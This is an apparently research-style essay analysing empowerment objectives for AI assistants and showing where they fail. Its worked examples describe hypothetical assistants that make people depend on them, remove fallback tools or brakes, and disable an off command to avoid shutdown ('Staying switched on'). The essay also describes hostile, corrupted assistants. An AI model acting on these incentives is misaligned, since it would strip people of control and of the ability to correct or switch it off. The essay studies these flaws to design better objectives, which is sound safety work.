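The last term, called goal-blind influence, is the influence that remains when the observer knows the goal. It comes from randomness in how the person acts, such as exploration, mistakes or indecision.

In an invented example, a person is equally likely to want the kitchen or the garden, and both doors work. They head for the place they want with some probability and otherwise wander to the other one.

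| How often they go where they want | Goal revelation | Goal-blind influence | Directed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An assistant that maximises directed information is indifferent between these three people, although the last one gets what they want only by chance.

If the assistant already has a good idea of the goal, it will prefer that the person wanders, so it would have a reason to distract them. Suppose the person wants to go to the kitchen on 99% of days. If they always go where they want, directed information is 0.08 bits, all of it revelation. If they wander off 10% of the time, directed information rises to 0.49 bits, while revelation falls to 0.02 bits.

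In the extreme case, the person has a settled goal and the assistant knows it. Revelation is zero because there is nothing left to learn about the goal. Goal-blind influence is also zero, because if the person pursues the goal without randomness, an observer who knows the goal and the situation can predict every action. The person generates no information, even if they get everything they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call maximising directed information and pursuing a goal "opposite activities", because the first requires randomness and the second tends to eliminate it.

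As an assistant gets to know someone, it can predict more of what they do. Their settled wishes then contribute less to the score, and their unpredictable behaviour makes up a larger share of it.

Random choices can also supply more bits than goals. Suppose a person walks twenty steps to one of four rooms, placing each foot at random on the left or right half of the carpet. If the state description records footprints, the choice of room supplies 2 bits and the foot placements supply 20. A longer walk increases only the bits from foot placements.

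Capacity is the sum of revelation, goal-blind influence and a "capacity margin", which is the influence that the person could exert but doesn't. On the toggle board, where the person keeps trying to enter a locked room, all 9 bits are margin. The margin is small in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' random environments, where every outcome is a possible goal and the simulated person pursues goals without randomness. Average capacity there was 0.585 bits, of which 0.497 bits were revelation.

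Revelation can fall short of its maximum because different goals lead to the same behaviour, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call aliasing, or because different behaviours lead to outcomes that look alike, which they call ambiguity. If a hundred goals lead to only two behaviours, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal. In the random environments, the observer began with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, of which ambiguity hid an average of 1.69 bits and aliasing an average of 0.14. An assistant could reduce ambiguity by making the controls more reliable, which would usually help the person. Aliasing is often harmless, since the same first move may be best for two different goals.

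Rewarding revelation instead of directed information would remove the incentive to encourage coin flips, but an assistant would still get no credit for serving a goal it already knew. The designer would also have to list the goals, and the list determines what counts as a whim. If it includes "step on the left half of the carpet", the footprints can reveal goals too.

### A guarantee that treats every whim as a goal

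The theorem of Myers and colleagues that links effective empowerment E to average reward J, √E ≤ (β/e) J, avoids choosing a list by treating every state as something the person might want. J lies between 0 and 1, and β measures the person's consistency: they choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value). The theorem holds when γ is close enough to 1, and its two assumptions are, more exactly:

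- Skill coverage: the person's reward function is equally likely to be any division of a fixed total among all the states, shifted so that the average is zero.
- Ergodicity: for some behaviour of the person and the assistant, every state has a positive probability of turning up in the future.

The proof begins with a long horizon. If the effects of any one step eventually fade, the present action has no effect on a very distant state. The two can still be correlated, because both depend on the person's reward function. The mutual information between the action and the distant state therefore cannot exceed that between the action and the reward function.

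The second part of the proof limits how much a person's actions can reveal about the reward function. A person for whom all actions are about equally good chooses almost at random, so their choices reveal little. So if someone's choices reveal a lot, some actions must have been worth noticeably more to them than others, which gives a lower bound on J.

The first part offers a partial answer to the problem of random choices. As γ approaches 1, the bits from the unlocked lamp shrink towards zero, because each random setting is soon overwritten. With the lock, the first press affects every later state, so this step of the proof does not apply. Many real decisions are more like the locked lamp, in that their effects last.

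The theorem only gives a minimum reward, so an assistant that produces more effective empowerment than another could still leave the person with less reward, as long as both rewards stay above their minimums. The minimum is also lower for more consistent people. If E is 0.01 in natural units (about 0.014 bits), J must be at least 0.27 when β is 1, but only 0.027 when β is 10. Very consistent people reveal their preferences even when little is at stake, so the same amount of effective empowerment is weaker evidence that they are gaining much.

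Skill coverage is the more restrictive assumption, and the toggle board shows how restrictive it is. With four rooms, a hub and seven toggles, there are 5 × 128 = 640 states, because being in the kitchen with the fifth toggle on is a different state from being there with it off. If every division of reward among the 640 states is equally likely, the values of the 128 board patterns within one room typically vary by about 100% of their average. The average values of whole locations vary by only about 8%, because differences between individual patterns mostly cancel out. Under this assumption, the person therefore cares far more about the pattern on the board than about which room they are in.

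Skill coverage gives zero probability to someone completely indifferent to the board, like the person in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example. Myers and colleagues note that the argument could work with other distributions of reward, but would need a correction term to favour the states that people are more likely to value. To write that term, a designer would have to know roughly what people want, which is also the difficulty with coarser state descriptions.

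### Magnified actions

An assistant can also increase a person's influence by magnifying the effect of each action. Whether this raises capacity depends on noise. If a wheelchair's two buttons always move it one metre left or right, the person's capacity is 1 bit. If the buttons move it a kilometre instead, the capacity is still 1 bit, because the two outcomes were already distinguishable.

With noise, small effects can get lost, and magnifying them makes them easier to tell apart. The standard model is

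S = gA + noise

where A is the size of the person's action, S is the outcome, and g is the gain, the factor by which the assistant magnifies the action. The average of A² is at most P, and the noise is normally distributed with variance N. Capacity is then

C = ½ log₂(1 + g²P/N)

If P/N is 1, gains of 1, 10 and 100 give 0.5, 3.33 and 6.64 bits respectively. Once the gain is large, each doubling adds about one bit, with no upper limit.

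Some magnification is useful. Power steering lets people with weak arms drive, and a person whose movements are lost in noise gains control when a device amplifies them. But the formula keeps rewarding amplification long after the person has all the control they can use. Making steering a hundred times as sensitive gives a driver many more distinguishable positions on the road only if they can move the wheel precisely enough to select one.

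The formula changes if the person's hand is unsteady. Suppose the hand adds a tremor with variance 1 before the device magnifies the movement, and P and N are also 1. A gain of 1 gives 0.29 bits and a gain of 10 gives just under 0.5 bits. No gain can give more than 0.5 bits, because the device magnifies the tremor along with the intended movement.

This limit disappears if the assistant treats the hand's actual position, which is the easiest thing for it to measure, as the action. The tremor then counts as part of what the person chose. With a gain of 10, the mutual information between hand and outcome is 3.83 bits. It would still be 3.33 bits if the person intended nothing and their hand only shook.

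Magnifying one control can also make another seem worthless. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) gives the formula for several independent controls:

C = max of ½ Σ log₂(1 + σᵢpᵢ)

Here σᵢ describes how strongly control i acts on the outcome and replaces g²/N above. The effort put into that control, out of a limited total, is pᵢ. The best division of effort puts the most into the strongest controls and none into those below a cut-off.

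With two controls of strengths 1 and 0.9 and a total effort of 1, losing the weaker one would reduce capacity from 0.56 to 0.5 bits. If the assistant magnifies the first control tenfold, that control's strength rises to 100. The weaker control then falls below the cut-off, so losing it would not reduce capacity. An assistant that maximises capacity would have no reason to keep the weaker control working, even if it were the brake.

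Belikov describes a related failure in agents that maximise their own influence. If nothing limits the size of their actions, they learn to make ever larger ones. The proposed remedy is to limit the range of actions, which limits P in the formula above. But an assistant helping a person can increase the gain g instead. Even if the designer limits how far the person can move a lever, the assistant can connect the lever to something more powerful, so the designer would have to limit g as well.

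### Variance as a substitute for capacity

Du and colleagues needed a measure they could compute quickly enough to train an assistant while a person was using it. In small grid worlds, they could count the distinct states that simulated runs reached. In continuous space, almost every run ends somewhere slightly different, so they used the variance of the final positions instead. From the current state, their program simulates several runs with random actions (ten in their spacecraft game), calculates this variance, multiplies it by a chosen weight and adds the result to the assistant's ordinary reward.

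In the one-dimensional model above, the variance of the outcome is g²P + N. This table compares this variance with capacity for P = 1.

| Gain | Noise variance | Capacity | Variance of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 bits | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.33 bits | 101 |
| 100 | 1 | 6.64 bits | 10,001 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 bits | 100 |

When the gain rises from 1 to 10, the person's contribution to the variance, g²P, rises a hundredfold, while capacity rises by a factor of less than seven. Rewarding variance therefore gives an assistant a much stronger incentive to magnify actions than rewarding capacity does. The assistant weighs the figure against its other rewards, and a large enough gain could outweigh any of them.

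In the last row, the person has no influence, but the noise alone produces almost as much variance as a tenfold gain did. Mutual information subtracts the uncertainty that remains when the action is known, but variance does not. An assistant that maximised variance could score highly by putting a wheelchair user on an icy slope, where the chair might slide anywhere.

Du and colleagues state that their measure assumes the same amount of noise in every state and effects that are large compared with the noise. If the noise is the same everywhere, it adds a constant to every score, and in the one-dimensional model variance ranks states in the same order as capacity. They also compared variance and capacity on a simulated pendulum, and both were highest when it stood upright, where a small push can send it either way. They acknowledge that the measure is sensitive to noise that differs between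 states, and leave a rigorous study of its properties to later work.

Repeating each action sequence several times and subtracting the variance between the repeats could correct for noise, but it would take more computing time. The measure would still favour the distance between destinations over the number of them. Two destinations a kilometre apart give a variance of 250,000 square metres if the person is equally likely to reach either. A thousand destinations spread evenly along a ten-metre corridor give about 8 square metres. If the chair is precise enough, capacity is 1 bit in the first case and nearly 10 bits in the second.

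## Derivations: scrambled controls and control that runs through the assistant

Rewarding goal revelation removes the incentive to encourage coin flips, but an assistant can reach the maximum score for revelation while giving people the wrong thing. Suppose a wheelchair has one button for the kitchen and one for the garden, and someone swaps the wiring. The person now always ends up in the wrong place, but an observer who knows about the swap can still tell from the chair's position which button they pressed, and so where they wanted to go. The chair's position carries as many bits about the person's goal as it did before.

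### Swapped goals

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for any number of equally likely goals. They start with an interface and a permutation σ, which reassigns the goals among themselves. On the scrambled interface, a person who pursues goal g behaves exactly as before but gets the results that pursuing σ(g) used to produce. Their Proposition 3 has two parts:

- Goal revelation stays the same.
- If pursuing one goal never used to achieve another, the probability of success falls to zero for every goal that σ moves. It stays the same for any goal that σ leaves in place.

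In the proof of the first part, revelation is H(ξ) − H(ξ | G), the uncertainty about the trajectory minus the average uncertainty that remains once the goal is known. Scrambling changes only which goal has which probability distribution over trajectories. The first term stays the same because the overall mix of trajectories does, and the second term stays the same because it averages over the same distributions in a different order. The second part follows from the assumption, since someone who wants the kitchen now gets the old results of pursuing the garden, which never included the kitchen.

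The paper's example has two goals. The working interface achieves the intended goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. An observer learns the full bit when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, so revelation is 0.9 bits. If the interface swaps the two goals, revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want.

An invented case with four equally likely rooms shows how badly revelation can rank assistants:

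| Where the assistant takes the person | Success | Revelation |
|---|---|---|
| The room they want | 100% | 2 bits |
| A wrong room, always the same one for each goal | 0% | 2 bits |
| A wrong room, picked at random | 0% | 0.42 bits |
| Any room, picked at random | 25% | 0 bits |

The assistant in the third row always thwarts the person, but it scores higher than the one in the fourth row, which succeeds a quarter of the time. Always avoiding the right room requires some knowledge of which room that is, and the outcome reveals this knowledge. An assistant that tried to help, and picked a wrong room at random when it failed, would have to succeed about 61% of the time to reach 0.42 bits.

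Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that no amount of revelation guarantees any success, and that the same is true of every other quantity that relabelling the goals leaves unchanged. Capacity is one such quantity because it depends on which outcomes a person's actions can produce, not on which action produces which outcome. The proof for revelation requires the goals to be equally likely. If some are more common, scrambling can raise or lower revelation, because the common goals may then lead to results that are easier or harder to tell apart. The change does not depend on whether the person succeeds.

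Information theory ignores labels for a good reason. A telegraph company can assign dots and dashes to letters however it likes, provided that the receiver has the same code book. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that an agent that learns a set of numbered skills for its own use is likewise unharmed if the numbers are exchanged. But labels matter to a wheelchair user who selects the kitchen and is taken to the garden, because no receiver decodes the result. First Contact, which describes an interface that learns what a user's commands mean, had already pointed out that randomly reassigned keys transmit as much information per step as correctly assigned ones.

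Proposition 3 assumes that the person keeps behaving as they did before. But a person who noticed the swap could press the other button and succeed 90% of the time again. Salge and Polani's language of gestures depends on the same kind of learning, which works well if there are few controls and mistakes do little harm, but badly if one of the buttons orders an operation.

An assistant that maximizes capacity also has no reason to keep the wiring the same from one situation to the next. If the wiring depends on the day of the week, the person has to learn seven arrangements, but capacity is still at its maximum every day because the calculation allows the person to choose a different button each day. Capacity falls only if the wiring changes unpredictably with each press, so that the button no longer determines the outcome.

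### Two channels in a row

A person who acts through an assistant influences the world through two channels. The first runs from what the person does, A, to what the assistant does in response, R. The second runs from R to the outcome, S. If the person has no other way to affect the outcome, then

I(A; S) ≤ I(A; R) and I(A; S) ≤ I(R; S)

This is the data-processing inequality. The outcome depends on the person's command only through the assistant's action, so any information about the command that the assistant loses cannot reach the outcome.

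Suppose the person has 16 possible commands, which can carry 4 bits. The assistant recognises 95% of them and does nothing in response to the rest, which reduces the first channel to 3.8 bits. Of the actions it attempts, 90% succeed and the rest visibly fail. Altogether 85.5% of commands take effect, so the two channels in sequence carry 3.42 bits. An assistant with a thousand possible actions still could not give this person more than 4 bits, because they can ask for only 16 things.

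The inequality in this form covers a single command, and it can fail when people react to events. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a small counterexample in which a random event occurs and the person's only action is to report whether it matched their goal. Someone who sees only the event learns nothing about the goal, but someone who has also heard the report can learn about it. The action therefore doesn't separate the goal from events in the way the inequality requires, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use directed information instead.

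For a single command, the probability of outcome s after action a is

p(s | a) = Σ p(s | r) π(r | a)

where the sum runs over the assistant's possible actions r, and π is its policy, the rule by which it responds. Capacity depends only on the left-hand side. If a person can open any one of 16 valves by hand, they have 4 bits. If they can ask an assistant to open any one of the 16, and it always does, they also have 4 bits. In the second case the assistant holds the valves, and it could open one without being asked or refuse to open any.

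The assistant's power can also grow faster than the person's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives the example of an assistant that does research and reports its findings, some of which only the assistant can understand. Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether this is a problem if people gain power too. Capacity from the person's actions measures their gain but not the assistant's.

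### Obedience as part of the environment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hold the assistant's policy fixed when they calculate capacity. They average over what the assistant does in each state, treat the result as the person's environment, and then search for the behaviour that gives the person the most influence. The search covers everything the person might do, but it doesn't include changes to the assistant's policy. The calculation therefore assigns the person the same influence over the valve whether they control it through a steel cable or through an assistant that has so far chosen to obey.

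A designer could instead score each arrangement under the worst policy the assistant might adopt. Valves that the assistant holds would then score zero. But a capable assistant could probably also stop the person from reaching their own valves, so every arrangement would score zero and the measure could not rank them. To compare arrangements, the designer needs some estimate of how likely the assistant is to fail.

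### Four tools or sixteen commands

In an invented example, an assistant can set up a person's home in one of two ways. It can give them tools that reliably produce any of 4 outcomes, which is 2 bits of empowerment. Or it can take over the tools and carry out any of 16 commands from the person, which is 4 bits as long as the assistant works. With probability q, the assistant fails, and nothing the person says has any effect.

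If the person uses the commands equally often and a failure is recognisable as a failure, the outcome fully identifies the command with probability 1 − q and reveals nothing about it with probability q. Capacity is therefore 4(1 − q) bits. At a failure probability of 10%, it is 3.6 bits, and an assistant that maximises capacity will take over the tools. Routing control through the assistant gives higher capacity as long as q is below one half. When q is just under one half, the person has 16 options on slightly more than half of days and none on the rest, which still scores slightly higher than having 4 options every day.

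Routing control through a more capable assistant can still score higher even if that assistant is less reliable. If it offered 256 commands, worth 8 bits, routing would score higher until the failure probability reached 75%.

The person might also keep the tools as a fallback. Suppose the commands cover everything that the tools can do, and the person finds out about a failure in time to use the tools instead. Capacity is then 4(1 − q) + 2q, so the fallback adds 2q bits. If q is 1%, that is 0.02 bits. The assistant will leave the tools in place if keeping them doesn't lower capacity in some other way. But if removing them made room for a seventeenth command, capacity would rise from 3.98 to 4.05 bits, and the assistant would remove them.

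The person in this example keeps the full formal right to switch the assistant off. If they did so, they would lose 2 bits if they still had the tools, and all 4 if they didn't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same problem in organisations, which may keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly difficult to intervene because they have no workable alternative. It recommends independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over. An assistant that maximises capacity has little reason to support any of these while failures are rare.

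The chance of failure, q, should also include the chance that the developer withdraws the service, since this has the same effect on the person's options as a fault in the machine. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that people who rely on an assistant for key tasks are at risk unless its developer commits to maintaining the service on fair terms.

### Staying switched on

An assistant that has made itself indispensable also has more reason to resist being shut down. Suppose one of the 16 commands switches it off permanently. Having this command available adds log₂ 16 − log₂ 15, or 0.09 bits, to the person's capacity at each step. If the person has no tools of their own, using it reduces their capacity to zero at every later step.

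If the assistant sums capacity over time with a discount factor of 0.9, it gains by disabling the off command when it expects the person to use that command with a probability above 0.26% per step. This threshold rises to 0.54% if the person still has the four tools, so fallback tools roughly double the risk of shutdown that the assistant will accept. The same dependence appears in Heitzig and Potham's analysis of pause and destroy buttons, which uses a different objective.

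Salge and Polani see a benefit in this. They conjecture that an assistant that maximised human empowerment over a long enough horizon would protect itself without a separate motive to do so, because it would foresee that people might need it later. In their thought experiment, a robot must either scratch one person or allow all the robots on earth to be destroyed. Asimov's laws, read strictly, forbid the scratch. Salge and Polani suggest that long-term human empowerment could favour it, since robots would prevent many worse injuries in future. That seems reasonable for a scratch, but the same calculation can justify ignoring an off command, and the people who give it may know something about the assistant that is missing from its own model.

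Salge and Polani's transfer empowerment rewards the person's influence on what the assistant senses, but this may not solve the problem. In one of their simulations, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them. Transfer empowerment is highest where the robot can see the person but is too far away for its safety shutdown to stop it.

But in open space, a robot that always moved in the opposite direction to the person would score the same. Likewise, an assistant that stops when told to continue and continues when told to stop gives the person 1 bit of influence over it, as much as an obedient assistant does, even though corrigibility requires obedience.

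Transfer empowerment can also make routing more attractive. Suppose the assistant in the home senses only its own movements, so the person's commands affect what it senses but the four tools don't. If the designer adds the two capacities with equal weight, the tools score 2 bits and the commands score (4 + 4)(1 − q) bits, so routing scores higher until q reaches 75% instead of 50%.

The outcome changes if the person and the robot both perceive the whole environment, because human empowerment and transfer empowerment are then identical, as Salge and Polani point out. The scores of both arrangements double, and the threshold returns to 50%. Salge and Polani nevertheless prefer to give the person and the robot different sensors, so that a designer can give a bit of human empowerment more weight than a bit of transfer empowerment.

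### Making the assistant plan for its own failure

An assistant has no reason to guard against its own failure if its world model never includes one. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham propose that the designer wrap the assistant's learned world model in a second model, which adds a probability δ at each step that the assistant fails, temporarily or permanently, and does nothing. They expect this to deter the assistant from making people depend too much on its presence.

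A second version allows for an assistant that turns against people. The wrapped model includes a flag that marks the assistant as corrupted, and at each step the assistant has some probability of becoming permanently corrupted. While the flag is on, the calculation reverses the sign of people's power, so the same planning procedure computes what a power-minimising assistant would do. The calculation reverses the sign again at the moment of corruption, so the uncorrupted assistant treats this future as a loss.

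The paper's conclusion mentions only a "small probability rate" of such failures. A small probability alone does not change the choice between tools and commands. If q is 1%, commands still score 3.96 bits and tools score 2. If the assistant instead picks one of its 16 actions at random when it fails, commands score somewhat lower, because the person cannot tell failures from obedience. But commands still score higher than tools until the assistant acts at random about 31% of the time.

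The appendix sets a stricter condition for the defunct version. The rate δ must exceed 1 − γ, where γ is the assistant's discount factor. If γ is 0.99, δ must be above 1% per step. At that rate, a permanent failure has a 63% chance of happening within 100 steps, and an assistant with this discount factor gives considerable weight to those 100 steps.

The home example shows what the condition achieves when the assistant maximises capacity. (Heitzig and Potham designed it for their own objective, which also penalises uncertainty.) Suppose the choice between tools and commands is final, and a failure is permanent. The discounted sums of capacity are

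tools: 2 / (1 − γ)

commands: 4 / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

The assistant chooses the tools if δ exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, which is 1.01% when γ is 0.99. This is nearly the same as the appendix's condition, but only because the commands are worth twice as many bits as the tools. If the commands are worth b bits and the tools d bits, δ must exceed (b/d − 1)(1 − γ)/γ. The table gives the failure rates above which an assistant with a discount factor of 0.99 would choose the tools.

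| Commands | Capacity while the assistant works | Rate needed if each failure lasts one step | Rate needed if failure is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 bits | 50% | 1.0% |
| 256 | 8 bits | 75% | 3.0% |
| 65,536 | 16 bits | 87.5% | 7.1% |

A designer who wants to prevent dependence therefore has to assume that the assistant may fail permanently, and has to raise the assumed failure rate as the assistant becomes more capable. If the assumed rate is far above the true one, the assistant will undervalue any help that depends on its working for a long time. For example, it might decline to run a heating system that it could run safely for decades. Even a low assumed rate gives the assistant a reason to leave fallback tools in place when removing them has no benefit.

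Assuming hostility instead of breakdown helps only if the assistant can't reach the tools. A hostile assistant could confiscate the four tools as well as ignore the 16 commands. In a single decision, the tools would then score 2(1 − q) and the commands 4(1 − q), so routing control through the assistant would score higher at any failure probability below 100%. If the tools include a mechanical lock to which only the person has the key, they keep their 2 bits whatever the assistant does, and the threshold returns to one half. If the assumed rate of corruption is high enough, an assistant would have an incentive to install such locks while it was still working properly.

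## Proposed repair: count goals attained instead of states reached

Capacity, effective empowerment and goal revelation don't account for whether people attain their goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that does. For each goal a person might have, the assistant estimates how likely they would be to attain it if they tried. It then combines the estimates into one figure in bits, without guessing which goal the person has. The equations here follow a separate paper from August 2026, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which derives more of the formula from axioms.

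### Goal-attainment capability

A goal is the set of all states in which the person would have what they want. For example, the goal of being in the kitchen contains every state in which the wheelchair is there, whatever else is true of the world. The goal family is the set of goals that the assistant treats as possible.

Goal-attainment capability, C(s, g), is the discounted probability that a person in state s would reach goal g if they pursued it. The assistant calculates it backwards from the end:

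- If s is in g, then C(s, g) = 1.
- If s is not in g and nothing more can happen, then C(s, g) = 0.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) is γ_h times the expected value of C(s′, g), where s′ is the next state.

The discount factor γ_h is slightly below 1, so a goal counts for a little less with each step the person waits. If γ_h is 0.99 and the chair is certain to reach the kitchen in two steps, C is 0.98. If the chair instead has a 10% chance of breaking down for good on the way, and otherwise arrives in two steps, C is 0.88.

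To calculate the expected value, the assistant assumes that the person pursues g, that the assistant follows its own policy, and that other people pursue a mixture of their possible goals. It therefore needs a model of how people with a given goal behave. This model can include their mistakes, habits and beliefs about one another.

This measure penalises scrambled controls. If someone has swapped the wheelchair's two buttons and the user has not noticed, both capabilities are zero. On the toggle board, every room has a capability of zero under the toggle policy and close to 1 under the assistance policy.

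Six axioms narrow down the formula for C. For example, C can be zero only if the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and raising the capability at any possible next state must raise the present capability. The axioms imply that C = F(E[f(C′)]) for some increasing functions f and F, where C′ is the capability at the next step. They don't determine f and F, and Heitzig and Potham describe their choice of plain averaging and a constant discount as pragmatic.

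### Individual power

Individual power combines the capabilities over the whole goal family:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to goals the person can attain reliably. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another between two coin tosses with four different outcomes in all. If ζ is 2, the first person has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, and the second has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. If ζ were 1, both would have 1 bit.

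Seven axioms force this form, and the proof uses them in four stages:

- Only the capabilities count, not which goals they belong to. Raising any capability raises power, unreachable goals add nothing, and a goal that two situations serve equally well does not affect which of them ranks higher. Power must then be an increasing function of a sum, Σ f(C).
- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power, so f must curve upwards.
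- Discounting every capability by the same factor does not change which of two situations ranks higher. Powers and logarithms have this property, but logarithms and negative powers are undefined when C is zero. This leaves C^ζ, and the upward curve requires ζ to be above 1.
- If a person's life has two independent parts, their power is the sum of the power they have in each. The capability to attain a goal in both parts at once is the product of two capabilities, so the sums multiply, and only a logarithm turns the product back into a sum.

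Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetric. A person who can choose any of four rooms has 2 bits, and one who always ends up in the same room has 0. If chance picks the room, each capability is ¼ and the person has log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits. The 2026 paper rules out negative values by requiring every state to belong to some goal, but some of its worked examples drop this requirement for the starting state.

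Individual power is never lower than capacity when goals are single outcomes, ζ = 1 and the person is perfectly rational. The two can differ greatly for a real person. If two buttons each misfire 10% of the time, capacity is 0.53 bits and individual power, with ζ = 2, is log₂(2 × 0.81) = 0.70 bits. If someone then swaps the buttons without the user noticing, capacity is unchanged but individual power falls to log₂(2 × 0.01) = −5.64 bits.

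### Aversion to disempowerment

An assistant may have to weigh one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham combine them as

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ is a positive number. Each person's term works like a penalty for powerlessness. If ξ is 1, the penalty is 1 for someone with 0 bits, ½ for someone with 1 bit and 1/16 for someone with 4 bits. Giving more power to someone who already has 4 bits can therefore remove at most 1/16.

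This protects a person's last choice. If ξ is 1, taking one person from 1 bit to 0 adds ½ to the total, and giving more power to one other person who has 1 bit cannot make up for it. Two such people could make up for it if both rose above 2 bits. In general, gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 such people cannot make up for the loss, so if ξ is 3, gains to seven people are not enough.

The formula treats time and uncertainty in a similar way:

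L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_rᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

Here γ_r is the assistant's discount factor, η sets its aversion to periods of low power, and ρ sets its aversion to uncertainty. If there is one person and ξ, η and ρ are all 1, the assistant minimises the expected discounted sum of 2^(−I).

This makes the assistant more cautious about taking over the four direct tools in the earlier home example. The tools give 2 bits, a penalty of ¼. The assistant's 16 commands give 4 bits while it works and 0 when it fails. If it fails with probability q, the expected penalty is (1 − q)/16 + q. The commands have a higher expected penalty than the tools once q exceeds 20%. When options are compared by capacity, the commands become worse only above 50%.

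The contrast is greater for more capable assistants. The table gives the failure rates above which the assistant would leave the person with the tools. For permanent failures, both discount factors are 0.99 and the rate is per step.

| Commands | One-step failure, capacity | One-step failure, L | Permanent failure, capacity | Permanent failure, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50% | 20% | 1.0% | 0.25% |
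| 256 | 75% | 24.7% | 3.0% | 0.33% |
| 65,536 | 87.5% | 25.0% | 7.1% | 0.34% |

Under L, the one-step threshold never exceeds 25%, however many commands there are, because the penalty for a failure is always 1.

Fallback tools also become more valuable. At a failure rate of 1%, keeping them adds 0.16 bits to L, about eight times what it adds to capacity. An assistant that maximised capacity would give them up for a seventeenth command, but one that maximised L would give them up only for a total of at least 19 commands. It would still take control of the tools' work, since a 1% failure rate is far below the threshold.

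The 20% figure assumes that people know about a failure before they choose what to do, so "the assistant has failed" is a separate state. If they discover the failure only after giving a command, they have 16 goals, each with a capability of 1 − q. With ζ = 2, individual power is then 4 + 2 log₂(1 − q), which falls below 2 bits only when q exceeds 50%. The assistant's caution therefore depends partly on how the designer divides events into steps.

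### Soft maximisation

The assistant chooses an action at random, with each action's probability proportional to 2^(β_r Q), where Q is the action's score in bits, calculated from L in the states the action might lead to. If β_r is 5, an action that scores 1 bit more than another is 32 times as likely.

Heitzig and Potham prefer a softer choice to full maximisation because the assistant's world model may be wrong, and because the measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, which full maximisation could drive to extremes. A softer choice relies less on small differences between scores.

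But some small differences matter. With β_r at 5, an assistant choosing whether to keep the fallback tools would remove them 37% of the time, even if removing them had no benefit. The supplement to the 2025 paper describes an assistant that opens boxes of switches, a few of which would destroy the world. Because the assistant maximises softly, it always has some probability of pressing one of those few. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the assistant could plan as though it would make many mistakes later, but use a higher β_r when it acts.

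### How many options to offer

Capacity never falls when a person gets another distinct option. Individual power can fall, because a longer menu leads to more mistakes.

Suppose the assistant offers k options, each of which attains a different goal. The person chooses an option with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where the one they want has a value of 1 and the others 0. They choose correctly with probability

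C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Individual power is then log₂ k + ζ log₂ C. As k grows, the first term rises and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), and therefore

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

If β is 3 and ζ is 2, the best menu has about 19 options.

| Options | Chance of choosing correctly | Individual power | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1 bit |
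| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.36 bits | 9.97 bits |

Heitzig and Potham conclude that their assistant would not overwhelm people with options. It would avoid the menu with 1,000 options, but at the supposed optimum the person still gets the wrong thing 47% of the time. If ζ is 2, the success rate at the optimum is never much above one half unless β is small. A ζ of 3 would reduce the menu to nine or ten options and raise the success rate to about 70%. A designer who chooses ζ for its mathematical symmetry therefore also affects how often people get what they want.

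### Commitments and requests for confirmation

People can use an assistant better if they know how it will respond. In an example from the 2025 paper, an assistant can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the assistant commits to an effect for each button, a rational person can get either task and has 1 bit. If it does A whichever button the person presses, the person has 0 bits. If it plans a response to each button but keeps the plan secret, the person has to guess. Their capability for each task is then ½, and with ζ = 2 they have −1 bit, which is worse than having no choice.

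The 2026 paper proves a more general result for one perfectly rational person. An assistant that can bind itself to a policy never loses by committing to the one it would have followed anyway, and it usually gains. Unlike capacity, this gives the assistant a reason to label its controls and keep their effects the same. It could not announce every detail of a complicated policy, so in practice it would have to choose what to explain.

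The assistant also has a reason to check commands that might be mistakes. Suppose the person wants A or B and presses the wrong button with probability ε each time. The assistant acts only after k identical answers in a row, the original command and k − 1 confirmations. If the answers differ, it starts again. The capability for each task is

C = γ_h^k p / (1 − γ_h^k r)

where p = (1 − ε)^k is the probability that all k answers are right and r is the probability that they differ. For an error rate of 10% and a γ_h of 0.99, the results are:

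| Confirmations | Final action is wrong | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.891 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.958 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 0.941 |

The assistant therefore asks once. A second request would prevent more mistakes, but the extra delay would slightly outweigh that benefit. The 2025 paper arrived at two requests from the same numbers because its formula left out the delay in the first round.

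The assistant may make fewer requests when the person makes more mistakes. At an error rate of 30%, the assistant asks twice, but at 48% it asks only once, because the person so often fails to confirm a correct command. It always obeys eventually, since a goal it never carried out would have a capability of zero.

These figures assume that the assistant considers only the person's current power. If it also values their later power, it has a further reason to delay an irreversible action, which would end the person's ability to choose. Delaying helps if the command was a mistake, but is less welcome if the person has made up their mind.

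### Pause and destroy buttons

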